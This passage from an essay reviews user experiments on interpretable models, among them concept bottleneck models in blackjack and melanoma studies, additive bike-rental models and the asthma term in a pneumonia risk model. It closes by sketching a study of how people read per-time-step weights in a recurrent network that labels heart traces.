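Later experiments used models that explain their answers in words rather than weights. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on named concepts. Participants could see the concepts, and some groups could also change them with sliders and watch the answer update.

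In the larger of two studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended moves based on pictures of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand. Furby and colleagues counted a player's move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide. They used an accurate model and a deliberately worse one, with four groups of players for each. The table leaves out the groups that also saw heat maps.

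| What players saw | Players' accuracy, model 98.9% accurate | Players' accuracy, model 81.3% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (sliders not used) | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders (sliders used) | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players did 6.4 points better with the accurate model when they could see the concepts, and 3.3 points better with the other model. This is the clearest benefit of a transparent model in any of these experiments, but each group had only about 13 people. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests only for an improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, and the paper makes many other comparisons. The sliders brought no significant improvement. As with the apartments, players with the accurate model would have done better if they had followed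 it every time.

The sliders matter because correcting concepts is supposed to be the main advantage of these models. In earlier tests, software replaced wrong concepts with the right ones and the final answers improved. When people made the corrections, the concepts often became more accurate, but the model's answers mostly didn't improve, except with the worse blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relies on different concepts from the ones people consider important. Leakage could have the same effect. Furby and colleagues also cite a document recommendation system in which users' edits improved the recommendations by 20–47%. The concepts in that system described the users' own interests, which users know best.

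In the other study, 12 doctors, both consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or a harmless growth. They used a model that was right on seven of the ten, and together with it they were 78.3% accurate. All 12 saw concepts and had sliders, so the results don't show whether the doctors would have done worse without these features, or better without the model.

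Furby and colleagues also report that the sliders helped the experts trust the model to the right degree. On photographs where they had changed a concept, the experts agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. On the others, they agreed 82% of the time. But the experts decided when to use the sliders, and may have done so when they already doubted the answer. Similar percentages also don't show that the experts agreed with the model when it was right. A doctor who agreed with the model on seven of ten photographs, including all three that it got wrong, would match its 70% accuracy but be right on only four.

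### Reading the curves of an additive model

Of the models in use today, additive models are probably the most similar to linear regression. They replace each weight with a curve, so a reader can look up how much any value of an input adds to the prediction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two ways of extending them to inputs that affect each other.

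Its main example is a model of bicycle rentals, in which the effect of the hour depends on whether people are at work. The usual extension adds a heat map for each pair of inputs that interact, which in this example splits the effect of the hour across one curve and seven heat maps. The paper's locally additive model has two curves for the hour. On the curve for working days, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction, and on the curve for days off it subtracts 122.

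Twenty-five people, from novices to experts in machine learning, used both displays to answer questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They answered 54% of the questions correctly with the curves and 34% with the heat maps. The 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert scored 65% with the curves and 31% with the heat maps.

The study did not balance the order of the two displays or the datasets they came from, so practice or easier data could account for some of the difference. Both models are also readable by design, and no group saw only predictions, so the study can't show that either display is better than predictions alone. The most interesting result may be the low scores, since even the experts, using the better display, got about a third of the answers wrong on questions that anyone should be able to answer by reading the plots.

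Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tried to make additive models easier to read by tailoring them to each user. They prepared 92 versions of a bicycle-rental model that were about equally accurate but differed in properties such as the number of inputs and the smoothness of the curves. In an experiment with 108 people, one group received versions chosen according to how well each person had understood the previous ones. Different people ended up with different models, but the quality of their insights did not improve significantly. The result is not evidence against transparency, because the control group had readable models too. Rosenberger and colleagues also cite two reviews of earlier experiments, which concluded that improvements in people's performance could not be attributed to explanations.

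Both groups said they understood the models well, but such reports are weak evidence of usefulness. In the blackjack study, players who had the accurate model but saw no explanations rated the quality of its explanations at 0.74 out of 1, the same as some groups that had seen the concepts. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature one, but they did not follow it more closely.

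### Auditors, developers and the asthma rule

Supporters of interpretable models can reply that these experiments mostly tested people with little training and little time. A developer or an auditor can study a model for weeks before anyone uses it, and finding flaws this way may be the main benefit of transparency. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their odd apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it would overprice extra bathrooms. They say this analysis would have been harder with a hidden model. Their participants saw the same $350,000 figure but mostly failed to draw the same conclusion, perhaps because they were trying to price apartments rather than find mistakes.

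*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case of this kind. Its additive model predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, and one term lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had made them less likely to die. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld that treatment. Because asthma had its own term, doctors could see the problem and remove the term before using the model.

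An auditor could also have found this flaw in an opaque model by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. But the auditor would have had to think of asthma first, whereas a readable model lists every term, including those nobody thought to check. The case is an example rather than an experiment, so it can't show how often auditors find or miss such flaws. Finding the flaw also depended on an input with a familiar name and on doctors who knew that asthma should not make pneumonia safer. Removing one term may not fix the model if other inputs, such as medication, carry part of the same effect.

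Technical training doesn't guarantee that people will read a model correctly either. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists using two tools, one for additive models and one for SHAP. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, according to a summary by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The experts who read the bicycle-rental plots also scored low, which suggests the same difficulty.

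Researchers could test the auditors' case by planting flaws in some models and not in others, then asking trained auditors to find them within a few hours. Half the auditors would see the whole model, and the rest could only enter inputs and observe the outputs. The researchers would count false alarms as well as flaws found, to tell whether the first group was more accurate or just reported more problems.

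### What a study of per-time-step weights would measure

None of these experiments used a recurrent network. An engineer reading NeuroView-RNN's weights has a harder task than the doctors who read the pneumonia model, because nobody knows in advance whether hidden unit 17 should count for or against a class at step 120. The averaged weight profiles are easier to read but less complete.

The apartment experiments provide a good template. Suppose a recurrent network labels heart traces as normal or abnormal. Every participant would see the same traces and predictions, and the groups would differ in what else they saw:

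- nothing
- the weight profile for each class
- the contribution of every time step on that particular trace
- the change in the score when each part of the input is replaced
- a weight profile from an unrelated network

The last of these is a placebo. If it helped as much as the real profile, the benefit would come from having something plausible to look at.

Participants could first predict how the score would change if a given second of the trace were different. Those shown the real weight profile might do worse than those shown no explanation, and probably would for the network that keeps a running total of its inputs. A group shown the measured effects of the inputs should do better than the weight-profile group, and the gap between those two groups would show how much the difference between hidden states and inputs matters to readers.

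Participants could then label traces themselves with the network's help. The researchers should report separately how often people accept its correct labels and how often they reject its wrong ones, since overall agreement can hide serious mistakes. If each person gave one answer, the study would need about 350 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. Collecting several answers from each person would reduce that number, but probably not to 12 or 25.

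Developers would try to find a planted flaw. The training data could include traces from a machine that leaves a brief mark in the first second of every abnormal trace. If the network stored this mark and used it later, the weight profile could lead developers to look at the wrong part of the trace.
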